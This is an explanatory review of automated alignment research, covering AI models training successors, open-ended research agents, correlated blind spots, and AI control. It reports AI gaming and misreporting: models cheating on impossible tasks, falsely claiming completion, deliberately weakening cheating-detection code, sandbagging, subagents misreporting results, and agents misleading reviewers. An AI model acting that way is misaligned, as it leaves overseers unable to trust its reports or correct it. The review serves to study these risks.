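In one part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, reversing the usual difference in ability. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best, with only about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on Petri's alignment score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

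This is the most direct evidence so far that one generation can help to align the next, but it covers a small and favourable case. Opus 4.8 scored only two points higher than Sonnet 5 on a general index of ability (158 against 156), and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. Petri was used both to guide Sonnet's work and to measure the result, so part of the improvement may be specific to Petri. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

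### Research without a score to improve

In all of these experiments, the agents could see a score that rose as they did better. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without such a score. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent, with six days, $3,000 for running AI models, and computing power for experiments. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about how to detect when a model's data no longer resemble its training data. A member of each original team then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

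Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human teams. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and never went back to them. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems human graders later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

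Kirgis and colleagues repeated one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, although this agent spent its money too quickly instead of too slowly. Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Newer models may do better, but the failures were in judging which evidence is good enough and when to start again, and people would need to trust that judgement before handing over alignment research.

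### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI system were trying to undermine it. In their account, each generation helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates how likely it is that the new system is not scheming. If that likelihood is high enough, developers use the new system, which then helps assess its successor.

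People can easily check some of this work, such as whether a program runs, but their judgement about other parts is unreliable. For example, someone has to decide how much a model's honesty in a test reveals about its honesty when it has real power, and they cannot give it real power to find out. If an AI that does this research were trained on human ratings of its answers to such questions, it would learn to give answers that people find convincing.

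Even if judging ideas is easier than producing them, as Leike argues, most of the ideas that reviewers accept could be bad if good ones are rare. Suppose that one alignment idea in 100,000 would work, and that reviewers recognise every good idea but also accept one bad idea in 1,000. Out of a million ideas, they would accept the 10 good ones and about 1,000 bad ones, so only about 1% of the accepted ideas would work. To raise that share, reviewers would have to become much better at rejecting bad ideas, because asking for more ideas would leave it unchanged.

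#### Shared blind spots

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a successor is scheming. Ten studies then find nothing wrong, and each finding is twice as likely if the successor is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the estimated chance of scheming should fall to about 1 in 4,000. But if all ten depend on one assumption and would be wrong together, they count as only one study, and the estimate should fall only to about 11%.

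Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems that do research to make this problem worse. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. A successor built from the same base may share those blind spots with the system examining it, and may also pick up traits through subliminal learning. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they differ from one another more than copies do. AI mistakes can also look unlike human ones, so human reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a secret test a file name that reveals to the model that it is a test.

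Bowkis and colleagues worry about kinds of errors that current models already make. They cite company figures showing that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. People can catch these errors fairly easily, but they would find it harder to catch an unjustified conclusion in a long safety argument.

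#### How supporters might answer

Human alignment research has the same weaknesses, and without AI help, people would have to rely on it alone. An AI that does alignment research could therefore be worth using even if it makes mistakes, as long as people trust it no more than its record justifies. Developers can also reduce shared blind spots by using models from different companies or by having people design some of the tests independently.

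Carlsmith proposes starting with the research that people can check and using it to make the rest easier to check. Wen and colleagues likewise think that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help AI systems work on problems that have no score. The studies support the first step, since agents are already good at improving a score that people have chosen. Nobody has yet shown that better scores on checkable problems lead to better judgement on the others, and the failed transfer to Sonnet 4 is weak evidence that they may not.

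Scientists normally find and correct mistakes when later work that builds on them fails. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot rely on this, because the failure might be a dangerous system already in use. Their argument is strongest for systems powerful enough to prevent correction. With weaker systems, developers can still find some mistakes safely, as OpenAI did before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

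### When the researcher is itself misaligned

A misaligned AI doing alignment research could deliberately sabotage the work. It could plant its own faults in its successor's training data, weaken a test that the successor would otherwise fail, or report that a good safety method does not work.

In research from 2025, Anthropic gave a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks some work on code for safety research. The code was meant to detect the same kind of cheating, and the model sometimes weakened it on purpose, although nobody had trained it to sabotage research. This shows that a fault from one part of training can spread to the work that should find such faults. It doesn't show that ordinary models do this, because the researchers had deliberately made it easy for the model to learn cheating.

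Later evaluations test whether a model can sabotage research without being caught, or whether it does so when nobody has suggested it. Anthropic's alignment team reported in 2025 that AI systems doing research can subtly sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In 2026 Eric Gan and colleagues published a benchmark for finding and repairing sabotage in machine-learning code. Like OpenAI's findings about sabotage by GPT-6 Astra, this work mainly concerns ability, and a model that can sabotage research may never do so.

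Evidence about what agents do by default is more encouraging, though limited. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in their agents' records that the agents had hidden or invented results to make a paper look better. Subagents, which handled parts of the task for the main agents, misreported results five times, and the main agent noticed each time. The agents knew they were being evaluated, however, which may have affected their behaviour. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some agents did try to mislead a reviewer, but apparently to get a higher score rather than to influence a successor.

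Developers can plan as if the AI researcher might be hostile, an approach called AI control. They limit what the AI can change, have other models review its work, and rerun some of its experiments themselves. Spot checks alone are fairly weak protection. If 10 out of 1,000 results were sabotaged and people reran 50 chosen at random, they would have about a 40% chance of including at least one of the sabotaged results, and they would still have to recognise the sabotage. Developers would do better to concentrate their checks on the results that matter most to safety decisions.

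### Results that would earn trust

Researchers can measure how reliable an AI researcher is before they depend on it, by using questions whose answers they know and the AI does not. Several of the tests that Bowkis and colleagues suggest work this way:

- Give agents the notes and code from a finished project that is too recent for them to have learned about, and compare their conclusions with the real ones.
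- Choose problems that only experts can judge, and see whether an oversight method helps non-experts to reach the experts' verdict.
- Have one team hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, look for them.
- Test whether agents can forecast events that depend on one another, since a safety assessment has to combine evidence of that kind.

Chen and colleagues add a test across generations. A forecasting agent would learn from the records of past models to predict which new faults the next model will have, and developers could check the predictions after training that model. If the agent gave 90% confidence to many predictions and about 90% of them came true, people would have some reason to believe its next safety assessment. Predictions that failed together would reveal a shared blind spot.

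The experiment with Sonnet 5 also suggests a harder test. Researchers could secretly give the supervising model a fault, let it align a more capable model, and ask an independent team to find out whether the fault had carried over. The team would choose its tests after training, so that neither model could prepare for them, and repeat them after further reinforcement learning. If independent teams caught planted faults in almost every trial, including faults they had never seen before, developers would have good reason to trust that method of supervision across a similar gap in ability. They would have to repeat the trials when the gap grew.

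Developers would also have to decide beforehand which results are good enough. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover to AI researchers may seem fine at first and that people could easily become complacent. Agents will probably succeed first at the tasks that are easiest to check, so a company that judged them by their early record would trust them with tasks that are harder to check before it had any evidence of how they perform on them.
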